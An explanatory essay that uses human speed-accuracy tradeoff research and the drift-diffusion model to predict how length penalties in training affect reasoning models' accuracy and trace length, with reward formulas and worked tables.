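# What human speed-accuracy tradeoff research predicts about compute-penalized AI reasoning

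## Speed and accuracy in people, length and cost in reasoning models

The speed-accuracy tradeoff is the tendency of faster decisions to be less accurate when ability and task stay the same. Psychologists have studied it since 1899, mostly in simple laboratory choices that take a second or less. Since about 2024, AI developers have faced a similar problem with reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. More reasoning often improves the answer, but it also costs money and keeps the user waiting, so developers train or instruct these models to reason more briefly. This is similar to fining a person for slowness, so research on the mistakes people make when hurried may help predict the mistakes models make when they reason more briefly.

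*Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* (Stafford, Pirrone and colleagues, 2020) explains that everyone who makes decisions trades speed against accuracy, deliberately or not, because information is uncertain and arrives gradually, and an accurate answer needs more of it. In the standard account, noisy evidence for each option adds up until the total for one of them reaches a threshold. *Toward a unified view of the speed-accuracy trade-off* (Standage, Wang and colleagues, 2015) calls this bounded integration. Raising the threshold makes decisions slower but more accurate. The drift-diffusion model is the best-known mathematical version of this account.

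The tradeoff assumes that ability and task stay the same. Practice makes people both faster and more accurate, which Standage and colleagues list as a well-known violation of the tradeoff. In their account, learning works like a drop in difficulty because the evidence gets stronger, and the threshold need not move.

### From Woodworth to the present

The first measurements were of movement. Woodworth showed in his 1899 dissertation that the accuracy of an action varies with its speed. In 1911 Henmon studied decisions by asking people which of two slightly different lines was longer and sorting their answers by how long each took. He found an orderly relation between accuracy and time. Garrett replicated the result in his 1922 dissertation and named it the "speed-accuracy relation". The subject then got only sporadic attention for nearly three decades (Heitz, 2014, *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*).

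The subject returned through statistics. Abraham Wald and Alan Turing had separately worked out how to decide between two hypotheses when gathering each piece of information takes time or money. An inspector who must accept or reject a batch of goods can test items one at a time and stop as soon as the evidence is good enough, which requires much less testing for the same error rate. In 1958 Becker tried this on people, who turned over lettered cards until they could tell which mixture of letters the cards came from, and they behaved roughly as Wald's procedure predicts. Two years later Stone turned the idea into a formal model of human choice.

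Ollman proposed a rival view, that hurried people mix careful decisions with blind guesses and time pressure changes only how often they do each. Some people do exactly this when the task is easy and the deadline is tight. But in 1973 Reed let people answer only at an unpredictable signal, which rules out planned fast guesses, and accuracy still varied with time. Guessing therefore explains only part of the effect of time pressure.

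In the 1960s, Fitts used a points system to control the tradeoff experimentally, and in an influential 1977 review Wickelgren argued that researchers should measure the whole curve of accuracy against time instead of a single average. Heitz and Engle showed why when they compared people with high and low working memory on a task of naming a letter surrounded by other letters, with deadlines from 200 to 700 milliseconds. On trials where the surrounding letters were distracting, both groups performed at about chance when rushed hardest and reached the same accuracy given enough time. They differed in how fast accuracy rose in between, so an average taken at one speed could have shown a large difference or none. Similarly, a benchmark that scores reasoning models at only one length of reasoning could show a large difference between them or none.

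*The samplr package*, a recent account of software for modelling cognition, summarises evidence that time pressure changes the threshold most, with smaller changes in how fast evidence builds and in the time taken by other processes, such as moving a finger. People also differ in how they balance speed and accuracy when nobody hurries them. In *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making in dyads*, people who took longer to choose were more often right (a correlation of 0.57). *The forced-response method* reviews studies that control when people respond, so that their preferred pace no longer confounds the measurement.

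### Three ways to hurry a person

The easiest way to make people answer faster is to tell them to. In an experiment in *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition*, 32 people watched moving dots, 20% of which drifted together to the left or the right, and judged the direction. They were told to be as fast as possible in some blocks of trials and as accurate as possible in others. They averaged 650 milliseconds per answer with 76.2% correct in the fast blocks, compared with 832 milliseconds and 78.8% in the accurate blocks. The people and dots were the same throughout, so the extra 182 milliseconds raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points.

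Instructions give only rough control over speed and accuracy, though. Heitz notes that people drift back towards their natural pace and can hardly keep more than three levels of urgency distinct. The usual request to be both fast and accurate is also contradictory, and Edwards joked that a computer would reject the problem as insoluble.

A deadline is more exact, because the experimenter sets a time limit and a tone or message signals when people have missed it. In *How Does Response Inhibition Influence Decision Making When Gambling?*, another group made a perceptual judgement in 493 milliseconds with 76% accuracy under a deadline, and in 691 milliseconds with 87% accuracy in blocks that favoured accuracy. Here about the same amount of extra time raised accuracy by 11 percentage points. The tasks differed, so the difference in gains is little evidence about the effect of deadlines, but it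 shows that the accuracy gained from a given amount of extra time varies.

The third method is to vary the payoffs. Fitts gave people a point for a correct answer within a set time and took a point away for a slow error. When he wanted speed, a slow correct answer lost half a point and a fast error lost a tenth. When he wanted accuracy, he swapped the two penalties. Swensson and Edwards later replaced the time limit with a penalty that grew with response time. A correct answer earns D − k·RT and an error earns −k·RT, where RT is the response time, D is the value of being right and k is the penalty per unit of time. Fast responses earn the most when D is small, but a large D makes it worth taking longer to be accurate. *Incorporation of a cost of deliberation time in perceptual decision making* reports a newer variant in which four people gained a point for each correct choice, lost one for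 each error, and were shown their points per minute. Random guessing earns nothing on average under these rules, so only answers that are both quick and right raise the rate.

These methods have different effects. In *Not all Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off Manipulations Have the Same Psychological Effect*, Katsimpokis, Hawkins and van Maanen (2020) found in three experiments that instructions and deadlines produce different curves of accuracy against time. Heitz classes instructions and deadlines as fast to take effect and payoffs as slow, because people have to learn what the payoffs reward. Asking a model to be brief, capping its output and training it with a length penalty probably do not all have the same effect either.

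### What a reasoning model is, and why developers want it to write less

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and the companies that build the models count and bill by the token. A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before its answer. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, this trace can be anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens long, depending on the problem. OpenAI does not show these tokens to the developers who use its models, but it charges for them as output.

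Models learn the habit through reinforcement learning. The developer sets problems, often ones whose answers a program can check, and has the model attempt each one several times. Each attempt gets a score, called the reward. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a trace of 500 tokens and one of 50,000 get the same score for the same answer. A length penalty is a term in the reward that lowers the score of longer outputs. In the simplest version in *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), a correct answer gets one point minus a small deduction per token, and a wrong answer gets zero. This is nearly the Swensson and Edwards scheme with tokens in place of milliseconds, except that the length of a wrong answer doesn't affect its score.

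The reasoning trace is often worth having. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compares the same small model, Qwen-4B, with reasoning switched on and off, a comparison similar to the one with the moving dots. With reasoning, the model answered 77.1% of questions correctly and used 8,728 tokens on average. Without reasoning, it answered 53.0% correctly and used 1,943. Reasoning therefore took about 281 extra tokens for each percentage point of accuracy gained. Nearly 2,000 tokens is a lot for a bare answer, so the model was probably still doing some of its working in the visible text when reasoning was off.

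Cost is one reason to want shorter reasoning. GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026 at $50 per million output tokens, so a 20,000-token trace cost a dollar. OpenAI says in *GPT‑6 Astra* that it trained the model to finish tasks in fewer tokens and so at lower cost. In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) examined 151 benchmark runs and found that hidden thinking accounted for 94.7% of the bill in the median run with reasoning switched on. They also found that more reasoning does not always improve accuracy. On difficult science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 1.7 points lower at its highest reasoning setting than at its second highest. Researchers call this problem overthinking, and the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models whose outputs on trivial problems are tens or hundreds of times longer than those of ordinary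 models, for marginal gains.

The other reason is waiting time. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested whether models can tell which way the symbols on an eye chart point. xAI's Grok took a median of 8 seconds in its fast mode and got 64.1% right. In its thinking mode, it took 85 seconds and got 96.6% right. OpenAI's GPT didn't improve with thinking. Its fast mode got 97.0% right in 70 seconds, and its thinking mode was slower and slightly less accurate. The times are rough because people measured them with stopwatches.

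Token count is an imperfect measure of waiting time. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of models that operate a computer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at low effort finished a task in 85.9 seconds with 1,795 tokens, while OpenAI's Astra at low effort used fewer tokens (1,579) but took longer (89.5 seconds). Even at low effort, both models beat the published human figures of 72.36% success in about 112 seconds. Their success rates were 87.6% for Opus and 90.8% for Astra, although *cua-speedrun* used 50 tasks and the human figures come from the full set of 369.

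Most users encounter length pressure through an effort setting, which controls how much a trained model reasons. OpenAI's settings run from "none" to "max", though not every model accepts every level. Anthropic's *Effort* describes five levels for its current models and calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", so at a low setting the model still thinks about hard problems, but less than it would at a higher one. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic advises starting at the default, "high", which already provides most of the gain in capability.

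Besides the reasoning trace, the effort setting affects how many files a model reads and how much of its work it verifies, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*. Anthropic warns that in long agent tasks, its smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely at low effort to skip a search, stop early or leave out a check.

Some developers have published how they build such controls. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained separate specialist models with different length penalties and context limits, then combined them into a product with three modes. DeepSeek describes the modes in terms similar to those in psychology textbooks. The quickest gives intuitive responses "based on habits or simple rules", and the next is "slower but more accurate". The most thorough mode also gets a written instruction that forbids shortcuts, so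 the product combines a training penalty with a verbal instruction. A much smaller model, *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), was trained with a penalty that applies only beyond a length budget and is largest on problems the model already solves reliably.

### Three differences between a hurried person and a penalised model

The question to test is whether penalizing tokens affects a model the way penalizing time affects a person. In both cases, using more of the penalized resource improves accuracy, and someone else sets the penalty. Three differences complicate the comparison.

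The human tradeoff assumes constant ability, but a length penalty acts mainly during training, which changes the model and may raise or lower its ability. If a penalised model writes half as much and scores as well as before, it may have become more skilled, as people do with practice. If it scores worse, it may be stopping too soon or may have lost some skill. Stafford and colleagues warn that neither speed nor accuracy alone measures a person's ability, and the same warning applies when comparing a model before and after such training.

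People under pressure can adjust immediately, and can adjust back. In *Distinct mechanisms mediate speed-accuracy adjustments in cortico-subthalamic networks*, the word "Fast!" or "Accurate!" appeared about a second before each trial, and people had to change their approach from one trial to the next. A model trained under a length penalty no longer faces that penalty when it answers users, but it keeps the habits the penalty produced, even on problems where brevity is a bad idea. An effort setting is somewhat like the on-screen cue, but the model's response to it is also learned in training. The difference between people and models is somewhat smaller in payoff experiments, because people also need time to learn how much they lose by answering slowly. When experimenters changed only the pause between trials, which alters the size of that loss, even the most sensitive people could need 20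 trials to settle, though a training run includes vastly more trials than that.

A model can also compute without writing. A person's response time includes all their thinking, spoken or silent, but a token count includes only the text a model produces. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passes every token through 61 layers of calculation, and none of the intermediate results appear in the text, so a penalty per token doesn't count that work. Training can therefore shorten a trace either by making the model do less work or by having it do the same work and write down fewer of the steps. Some researchers pursue unwritten reasoning on purpose. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) presents one such method as a way to reduce the computation that written chains of thought require.

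## How much thinking is worth its price: the drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model gives formulas for how often a decision-maker errs and how long a decision takes. When time is penalized, the formulas also give the best decision threshold, and therefore how long to think about a problem of a given difficulty. They predict which problems will see the largest drop in accuracy when the penalty rises, and researchers can test those predictions on people and reasoning models.

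### From evidence to a decision

Krajbich (2026), in *The Drift Diffusion Model*, compares the build-up of evidence to a tug-of-war. For someone judging which way moving dots drift, the model keeps one running total, x, which is the evidence for the correct answer minus the evidence for the wrong one. The total starts at zero and changes over each short interval dt by

dx = A·dt + c·dW

A is the drift rate, the average speed at which evidence builds towards the correct answer. It depends on both the person's ability and the problem, so the same dots can have different drift rates for different viewers. The term c·dW is noise, a random push that averages to zero. The person gives the correct answer if x reaches +z first and the wrong answer if it reaches −z first, where z is the threshold. The full response time is the decision time plus the non-decision time, T₀, which covers seeing the dots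 and moving a finger.

Only the relative sizes of A, c and z matter. Doubling all three changes neither the errors nor the times, so one of them can have any convenient value, and here c is 1. The formulas in Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, then become

error rate = 1 / (1 + e^(2Az))

mean decision time = (z/A) · tanh(Az)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. The time formula follows from the error formula. When the decision ends, x is at +z on correct trials and −z on errors, so its average is z times (1 − 2 × error rate), which equals z·tanh(Az). Since x rises by A per unit of time on average, dividing its average final value by A gives the average decision time.

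With A = 1 and z = 1, the error rate is 12% and the mean decision time is 0.76 units. Raising z to 2 lowers the error rate to 2%, but decisions take two and a half times as long.

This simple version predicts that errors take as long as correct answers, which is rarely true in real data. According to Krajbich, Roger Ratcliff solved the problem in 1978 by letting the drift rate vary from trial to trial. Most errors then come from trials with a low drift rate, which are also slower. Letting the starting point vary instead makes errors faster, because a total that starts near the wrong threshold can reach it quickly. The model fits data better with these additions, but it then has no simple formula for the best threshold, so the calculations below use the simple version.

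### Why a threshold is an efficient way to stop

The model is a continuous form of Wald's procedure for testing a batch of goods one item at a time. After each item, the inspector works out how many times more probable that result would be if the batch were good than if it were bad. The inspector adds the logarithm of this ratio to a running sum, which measures the overall weight of evidence, and stops when the sum reaches an upper or lower limit. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other procedure with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. As the observations get smaller and more frequent, the running sum becomes the x of the drift-diffusion model.

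The same reasoning explains the error formula. When the total is x, the log odds in favour of the leading answer are 2A times the distance of x from zero. At the threshold, the odds that the leading answer is correct are therefore e^(2Az) to 1, so the error rate is 1/(1 + e^(2Az)).

Stopping at a threshold takes less time on average than stopping at a fixed time with the same error rate. Suppose a person with A = 1 must answer at a set moment and picks whichever side the total is on. By a formula from Bogacz and colleagues, this person needs 2.3 units of time to reach an error rate of 6.4%. A person who stops at a threshold reaches the same error rate in 1.17 units on average, about half as long, because clear cases end early and leave more time for unclear ones.

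### Putting a price on time

Wald's theorem says how to stop, but not how high to set the threshold. That depends on what time costs. Suppose an error costs one point and each unit of time costs λ points. The best threshold minimises

λ × mean decision time + error rate

This is the payoff scheme of Swensson and Edwards with everything divided by D, the value of being right, so λ equals k/D. Non-decision time adds the same cost at every threshold and drops out of the choice. Edwards solved the problem in 1965. Writing u for Az, the total cost is

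(λ/A²) · u · tanh(u) + 1 / (1 + e^(2u))

Raising the threshold increases the first term and reduces the second. At the best threshold the two changes cancel, which happens when

sinh(2u) + 2u = A²/λ

The left side grows steadily from zero without limit, so there is always exactly one solution. There is no direct formula for u, but a computer can find it immediately.

With A = 1 and λ = 0.1, the right side is 10 and u = 1.344, since sinh(2.688) is 7.31 and 7.31 + 2.69 = 10. The best threshold is 1.34, with a mean decision time of 1.17 and an error rate of 6.4%. Raising the time penalty λ to 0.5 lowers the right side to 2 and u to 0.465, since sinh(0.93) is 1.07 and 1.07 + 0.93 = 2. The mean decision time drops to 0.20 and the error rate rises to 28%.

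The lower threshold is the right response to the new time penalty because it reduces the loss to 0.38 points per decision. Keeping the old threshold would lose 0.65 points, 0.59 of them to time, which is more than the 0.50 lost by guessing immediately.

Difficulty has a less obvious effect. This table gives the best thinking time and the resulting error rate for an easy, a medium and a hard problem under both compute penalties.

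| Drift rate | Time at λ = 0.1 | Error at λ = 0.1 | Time at λ = 0.5 | Error at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (easy) | 0.28 | 0.6% | 0.18 | 3.3% |
| 1 (middling) | 1.17 | 6.4% | 0.20 | 28.3% |
| 0.3 (hard) | 0.54 | 39.1% | 0.02 | 47.8% |

At the lower time penalty, the best time to spend on the hard problem is less than half that for the middling one. Reducing its error rate to 6.4% would take 13 units of time and incur a penalty of 1.3 points, more than the penalty for an error. It is better to look briefly and then give what is nearly a guess. At the higher time penalty, even a brief look is barely worthwhile, and the best time falls by 96%. Bogacz and colleagues found the same pattern for all four goals they studied: the best threshold rises and then falls as the drift rate increases. It is zero when the drift rate is zero, because waiting provides no information, and low when the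 drift rate is very high, because a low threshold is then accurate enough.

Under this formula, the problem that deserves the most time has a drift rate of about 0.7 at λ = 0.1 and about 1.6 at λ = 0.5. A higher drift rate means an easier problem, so the longest deliberation should move to easier problems as the penalty on time rises.

### One threshold for every problem

All this assumes the solver knows how hard a problem is before working on it. A solver that can't tell has to use the same threshold for every problem. Here is what happens if it halves that threshold from 1 to 0.5.

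| Drift rate | Time at z = 1 | Error at z = 1 | Time at z = 0.5 | Error at z = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (easy) | 0.33 | 0.2% | 0.15 | 4.7% |
| 1 (middling) | 0.76 | 11.9% | 0.23 | 26.9% |
| 0.3 (hard) | 0.97 | 35.4% | 0.25 | 42.6% |

The error rate rises by 4.5 percentage points on the easy problem, 15 on the medium one and 7 on the hard one. Easy problems lose little accuracy because strong evidence reaches even a low threshold on the correct side. Hard problems have little accuracy to lose, since the solver was often close to guessing. Medium problems lose the most because the solver was getting most of them right only by waiting for enough evidence.

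A solver with a single threshold divides its time differently from one that can judge difficulty. It always spends longer on harder problems, before and after the change. The change also cuts the time spent on the hard problem by the largest share, about three quarters, compared with a little over half for the easy one.

We can't tell the two kinds of solver apart by their accuracy losses. When the price rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the solver that adjusts its threshold to each problem also loses the most accuracy on the medium problem: about 22 points, compared with 3 on the easy problem and 9 on the hard one. The solvers differ in how long they spend on the hardest problems.

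### Whether people set the threshold well

Busemeyer and Rapoport tested Edwards's solution in 1988 by charging people for observation time. Bogacz and colleagues report that people chose thresholds close to those that minimised the total cost.

Most experiments don't penalise time directly, but each session has a fixed length, so a slow decision leaves less time for later ones. Researchers then judge people by their reward rate, which is the share of correct answers divided by the average length of a trial, including the pause before the next problem. According to Standage and colleagues, it is widely accepted that people try to maximise this rate.

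The experiment in *Incorporation of a cost of deliberation time in perceptual decision making* penalized slow decisions without telling its four participants. They first practised judging moving dots until their points per minute were stable. The researchers then added hidden deadlines to a random half of the trials. A trial that ran past its deadline ended, much as it would have if the participant had blinked. The deadlines would have cancelled about 10% of trials if participants had kept their old pace.

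All four people sped up, and fewer than 5% of trials were cancelled. Three were clearly faster within the first session, after only 9 to 12 cancellations. Response times fell by 34% on trials with no overall motion and by 8.6% on trials with the strongest motion. Accuracy fell slightly, and the drop was statistically reliable only when the researchers pooled the data from all four people. Lower thresholds, rather than changes in drift rate, explained almost all of the change in speed. The fitted thresholds also fell as each decision went on, in every phase of the experiment.

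The participants appeared to use one threshold for every level of difficulty, which fits their response times. Lowering a shared threshold saves the most time on trials where the evidence is weakest. People also had the least accuracy to lose on those trials, because they were at or near chance however long they looked. The participants earned an estimated 99.2% of the best possible rate both before and after the deadlines were introduced. Three of the four would have earned less if they had kept their old thresholds.

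After the deadlines ended, three of the four participants slowed down again, but their thresholds didn't quite return to the original level. Such a small sample is weak evidence about people in general, but it clearly shows that people can respond to a small change in time pressure, and that some of the haste can remain after the pressure is gone.

Larger experiments show people performing further from the optimum. For any error rate, the drift-diffusion model gives the decision time that would maximise a person's reward rate, as a fraction of the rest of the trial. This curve is the same for every task and person, so researchers can pool very different results and compare them with it. The optimal fraction is zero for problems so easy that nobody errs, peaks at an error rate of around 17%, and returns to zero for pure guessing.

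Holmes and Cohen (2014), in *Optimality and Some of Its Discontents*, review two experiments that made this comparison. Twenty people judged moving dots, and 60 judged whether more than half of 100 positions on a screen contained stars. Everyone was told to earn as much as possible. The 30% who earned the most were close to the curve. Most of the others took too long to decide, which made them more accurate but reduced their earnings.

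Practice helps with this. In *Acquisition of decision making criteria* (Balci, Simen and colleagues, 2010), 17 people judged moving dots in 13 to 15 daily sessions. Each session had five blocks of five minutes, and the share of dots moving together was fixed within a block at 0%, 4%, 8%, 16% or 32%. A correct answer earned two cents, and an error carried no penalty except the lost time. At first people waited too long, as though errors were fined. Over about five sessions, their decision times fell to the best level on the three easier kinds of block. Their accuracy did not drop, because their drift rates rose with practice and roughly offset the effect of their lower thresholds.

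A computer model described by Standage and colleagues also starts with a threshold that is too high and lowers it with experience. It learns by reinforcement which threshold brings the most reward.

On the two hardest kinds of block, people waited too long throughout the experiment. They earned about 98% of the maximum on the three easier kinds, but 90% when 4% of the dots moved together and 78% when none did. The best strategy when no dots moved together was to press a key immediately, but nobody had told the participants that some blocks contained no signal, so some of them may have kept looking for one. Balci and colleagues found that a single threshold described most people's behaviour well, at least on the easier blocks. Using one threshold barely reduced their earnings there, so working out a separate one for each block may not have been worth the effort.

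*Of monkeys and men* cautions that such figures come from comparing people with the best constant threshold, and that a threshold that changes during a decision can do better, though perhaps not by much.

#### Why people wait too long

The obvious explanation is that people are attached to being right. Balci and colleagues measured this attachment by calculating the error penalty that would make each person's behaviour optimal. The implied penalty shrank with practice until it was indistinguishable from zero.

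Poor timing is another explanation. Someone who misjudges the pause between problems will misjudge what a second is worth. Reward falls faster when the threshold is too low than when it is too high, so someone unsure of the best threshold does better to aim a little high. Balci and colleagues tested the timing explanation by asking the same people to reproduce a one-second interval. The variability of each person's attempts accounted for 45% of the differences in how far people were from the best decision times.

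Neither explanation accounts for how long people spend on the hardest problems. *When to choose* (Masís, Melnikoff and colleagues, 2023) points out that even a person who hates errors, or who times badly, should answer quickly when the right answer is impossible to find. Instead, people exceed the best time by the most on very hard choices. The paper suggests that people seek information as well as reward. Its model, in which a decision-maker stops when the rate of learning about the answer peaks, reproduces the excess deliberation on very hard problems.

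They also ran simulations in which longer deliberation makes the solver more skilled. Solvers that gave some weight to information got less reward at first, but over a wide range of settings they got more in total than solvers that always maximised their current reward. This result depends on the assumption that deliberation improves skill, in which case some of the time that looks wasted is practice.

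*Tuning the speed-accuracy trade-off to maximize reward rate in multisensory decision-making* (Drugowitsch, DeAngelis and colleagues, 2015) found near-optimal reward rates when people combined evidence from more than one sense. On the whole, people adjust their thresholds in the right direction and get close to the best setting with practice, but they are too cautious and spend too long on problems they can't solve. They usually lose little reward by being too cautious. In an example from Holmes and Cohen, a threshold about a quarter away from its best value loses only about 1.3% of the reward.

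### Two predictions for reasoning models

With tokens in place of time and the length penalty as λ, the predictions depend on whether the reasoning model can judge difficulty.

If it can, and if training has found the most rewarding policy, its traces should lengthen as problems get harder, up to a point, and then shorten. A heavier penalty should make it give up on the hardest problems first, and its longest traces should occur on easier problems than before.

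If a model can't estimate a problem's difficulty, and training has in effect lowered a single threshold for all problems, its longest reasoning traces should still be on the hardest problems, even under a heavy compute penalty. Its accuracy should fall most on problems of medium difficulty.

To test this, a researcher could group problems by how often the model solves them without a penalty, then compare accuracy and token counts within each group. An average over a whole benchmark would hide the pattern. If most of the problems were very easy or nearly impossible, shorter reasoning could even appear to barely reduce accuracy. Both kinds of solver lose the most accuracy on problems of medium difficulty, so trace length on problems the model almost never solves is a better way to tell them apart.

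The human results favour a single threshold for all difficulties. But people in these experiments made at most thousands of decisions, and Balci and colleagues suspect that setting a separate threshold for each difficulty wasn't worth the effort. Training can apply the same penalty over far more attempts, so a model has a better chance of learning when to give up, provided that early signs show how hard a problem is.

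These predictions could hold less well for reasoning tasks. Giving up loses more accuracy on a mathematics problem, where a guess is almost always wrong, than on a choice between left and right, where a guess is correct half the time. The exact figures above are also for two-choice problems, and Krajbich notes that researchers understand the model much less well when there are more options.

The best thinking time also depends on which answers are penalized for length. If only correct answers are, as in *Think Dense, Not Long*, the best time on the hard problem at λ = 0.1 nearly doubles, from 0.54 to 1.0, while the best time on the middling problem stays at about 1.1. The solver still has a reason to stop, since extra time reduces its reward when the answer is right, but it has much less reason to give up early on hard problems.

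## How length penalties work and where they cost accuracy

The predictions about difficulty assumed a fixed penalty per unit of time, applied to right and wrong answers alike. Few length penalties work this way. Some discard whatever comes after a limit, some reward a model for matching a length stated in the prompt, and many penalize length only in correct answers. The type of penalty determines whether a model gains anything by giving up on a problem it can't solve.

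### The reward formulas

Training typically uses 8 or 16 attempts at each problem and compares each attempt's score with the average across those attempts, so only differences between scores matter. In the formulas below, n is the number of tokens in an attempt, and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The simplest penalty is a hard cutoff. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, discard everything after the first L tokens before they score an attempt:

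reward = 1 if the first L tokens contain a correct answer, otherwise 0

A correct answer that ends just past the token limit scores the same as a wrong one. Hou and colleagues also state the limit in the prompt, and in some runs they lower it in rounds from 4,000 to 2,000 tokens. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reward with a limit of 4,000 tokens. Such a limit is close to a human deadline, but it applies only during training. One small model trained down to the 2,000-token limit still averaged 5,631 tokens on the AIME, a difficult American high school mathematics competition.

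Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put a target in the prompt instead, such as "Think for 2,000 tokens", and vary the number between 100 and 4,000:

reward = y − α · |target − n|

They set α to 0.0003, so missing the target by 1,000 tokens in either direction costs 0.3 points. A second version, L1-Max, treats the number as a maximum:

reward = y · clip(α · (target − n) + 0.5, 0, 1)

Here clip keeps the result between 0 and 1. Both versions resemble a spoken instruction combined with a reward that trains the model to follow it. On mathematics problems, the exact version's average length was about 3% off the target, which is much more precise control than instructions give over people.

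Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, compare each attempt with the shortest and longest attempts at the same problem:

s = 0.5 − (n − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A correct attempt receives its ordinary reward plus the length score s. A wrong attempt receives s only when s is negative, so being long can lower its reward but being short can't raise it. The human equivalent is a payoff that depends on how fast the same person was on other tries.

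The penalty in Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, applies only to correct answers:

reward = y · (1 − α · σ((n − m) / d))

The mean and standard deviation of the correct attempts' lengths are m and d, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Since α is below 1, a long correct answer always scores more than a wrong one. This is also a payoff, but the closer match to Swensson and Edwards's scheme is a plain charge on every answer, which He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, use as a test case:

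reward = y − n / n_max

The next table shows the scores of four invented answers under each formula. The limit and target are both 2,000 tokens, α is 0.0003 for both L1 versions and 0.2 for Arora and Zanette's reward, s has a weight of one, and n_max is 10,000.

| Penalty | Correct, 1,000 tokens | Correct, 3,000 tokens | Wrong, 1,000 tokens | Wrong, 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cutoff | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
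| Exact target | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| Maximum target | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Shorter than other attempts | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Correct answers only | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain charge | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

Under the exact target, the two correct answers tie because one is 1,000 tokens too short and the other 1,000 too long. Under the cutoff, the longer correct answer scores zero. Wrong answers score zero at any length under the cutoff, the maximum target and the correct-only penalty. Under the other three formulas, the long wrong answer scores below the short one.

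### What a hopeless problem costs

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem if it reasons for 8,000 tokens and no chance if it answers at once. A correct answer earns one point, and the length penalty is one point per 100,000 tokens, so the long attempt loses 0.08 points. If the penalty applies to every answer, the long attempt earns 0.02 − 0.08 = −0.06 points on average, and the model does better to give up. If the penalty applies only to correct answers, the long attempt earns 0.02 × (1 − 0.08), or about 0.018 points on average, and the model does better to continue.

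Penalizing length only in correct answers in effect multiplies the penalty by the chance of success, so here the average penalty falls from 0.08 points to 0.0016. On a hopeless problem it is almost zero. Arora and Zanette's formula lowers the penalty further on problems whose correct solutions vary widely in length, because it divides by d. A hard cutoff also gives the model no reason to stop before the limit.

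These designs should therefore save tokens on different problems. A penalty on only correct answers should shorten traces most on easy problems and least on the hardest. A penalty on all answers, right or wrong, should make a model that can judge difficulty give up on the hardest problems first.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*. They trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B under different rewards and kept everything else the same. The table lists two of their runs alongside the cutoffs of Hou and colleagues (first row) and Liu and colleagues (second row). MATH is a collection of competition problems, most of them easier than those on the AIME. Accuracy changes are in percentage points.

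| Penalty and model | Tokens saved, MATH | Accuracy, MATH | Tokens saved, AIME | Accuracy, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff lowered to 2,000, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 65% | +0.3 | 64% | −2.3 |
| Cutoff at 4,000, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 59% | +0.6 | 76% | +0.2 |
| Correct answers only, self-adjusting, Qwen3-1.7B | 62% | −0.4 | 33% | +6.7 |
| Plain charge, Qwen3-1.7B | 90% | −20.8 | 86% | −30.0 |

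The correct-only penalty saved about twice the share of tokens on MATH as on the AIME, as predicted. (The accuracy gain on the AIME is two problems out of 30.) Arora and Zanette found a larger gap. Their penalty saved 77% of tokens on grade-school word problems and 22% on the AIME, compared with the same training without a penalty. The 4,000-token cutoff saved a larger share on the AIME than on MATH, as a deadline should, because only long traces reach it.

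The plain length penalty shortened traces by nearly the same proportion everywhere rather than making the model give up selectively, so AIME traces remained about three times as long as MATH traces. Partway through the run, the model used 41% fewer tokens on MATH, and its accuracy had fallen by two points. By the end, it used 561 tokens per MATH problem, down from 5,553, and solved none of the AIME problems.

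Lee and colleagues report this kind of collapse in all eight methods that apply a continuous length penalty to wrong answers, and in one of six others. (These add up to 14, although the paper describes 11 configurations.) They trace it to GRPO, a common training method that divides each attempt's distance from the average score by the spread of scores for that problem. If every attempt is wrong, the scores differ only because the lengths do, and the division enlarges that difference. With two wrong attempts, the shorter always gets +1 and the longer −1, however small the penalty. The developer's setting therefore doesn't determine how strongly the penalty applies when every attempt is wrong. The same happens when every attempt is correct. Arora and Zanette left out the division for this reason, after seeing it shorten answers so fast that accuracy dropped sharply.

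The eight-to-one contrast is less clear than it looks. Lee and colleagues also ran a series with very small length penalties on wrong answers, and every run collapsed, but their printed formula gives longer wrong answers a higher score, the reverse of what their text describes. The plain length penalty doesn't have this ambiguity. Penalizing only correct answers isn't fully safe either, since one such penalty with a fixed rate collapsed in one of its two runs.

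He and colleagues got a different result when they applied their plain length penalty to the larger Qwen3-4B. Traces became shorter at first with no loss of accuracy, but their average length later rose again because wrong answers were getting longer. The researchers suspect that continued training had damaged the model's ability to complete a solution, causing it to produce incoherent text. Neither experiment produced a model that stopped early on problems it could not solve.

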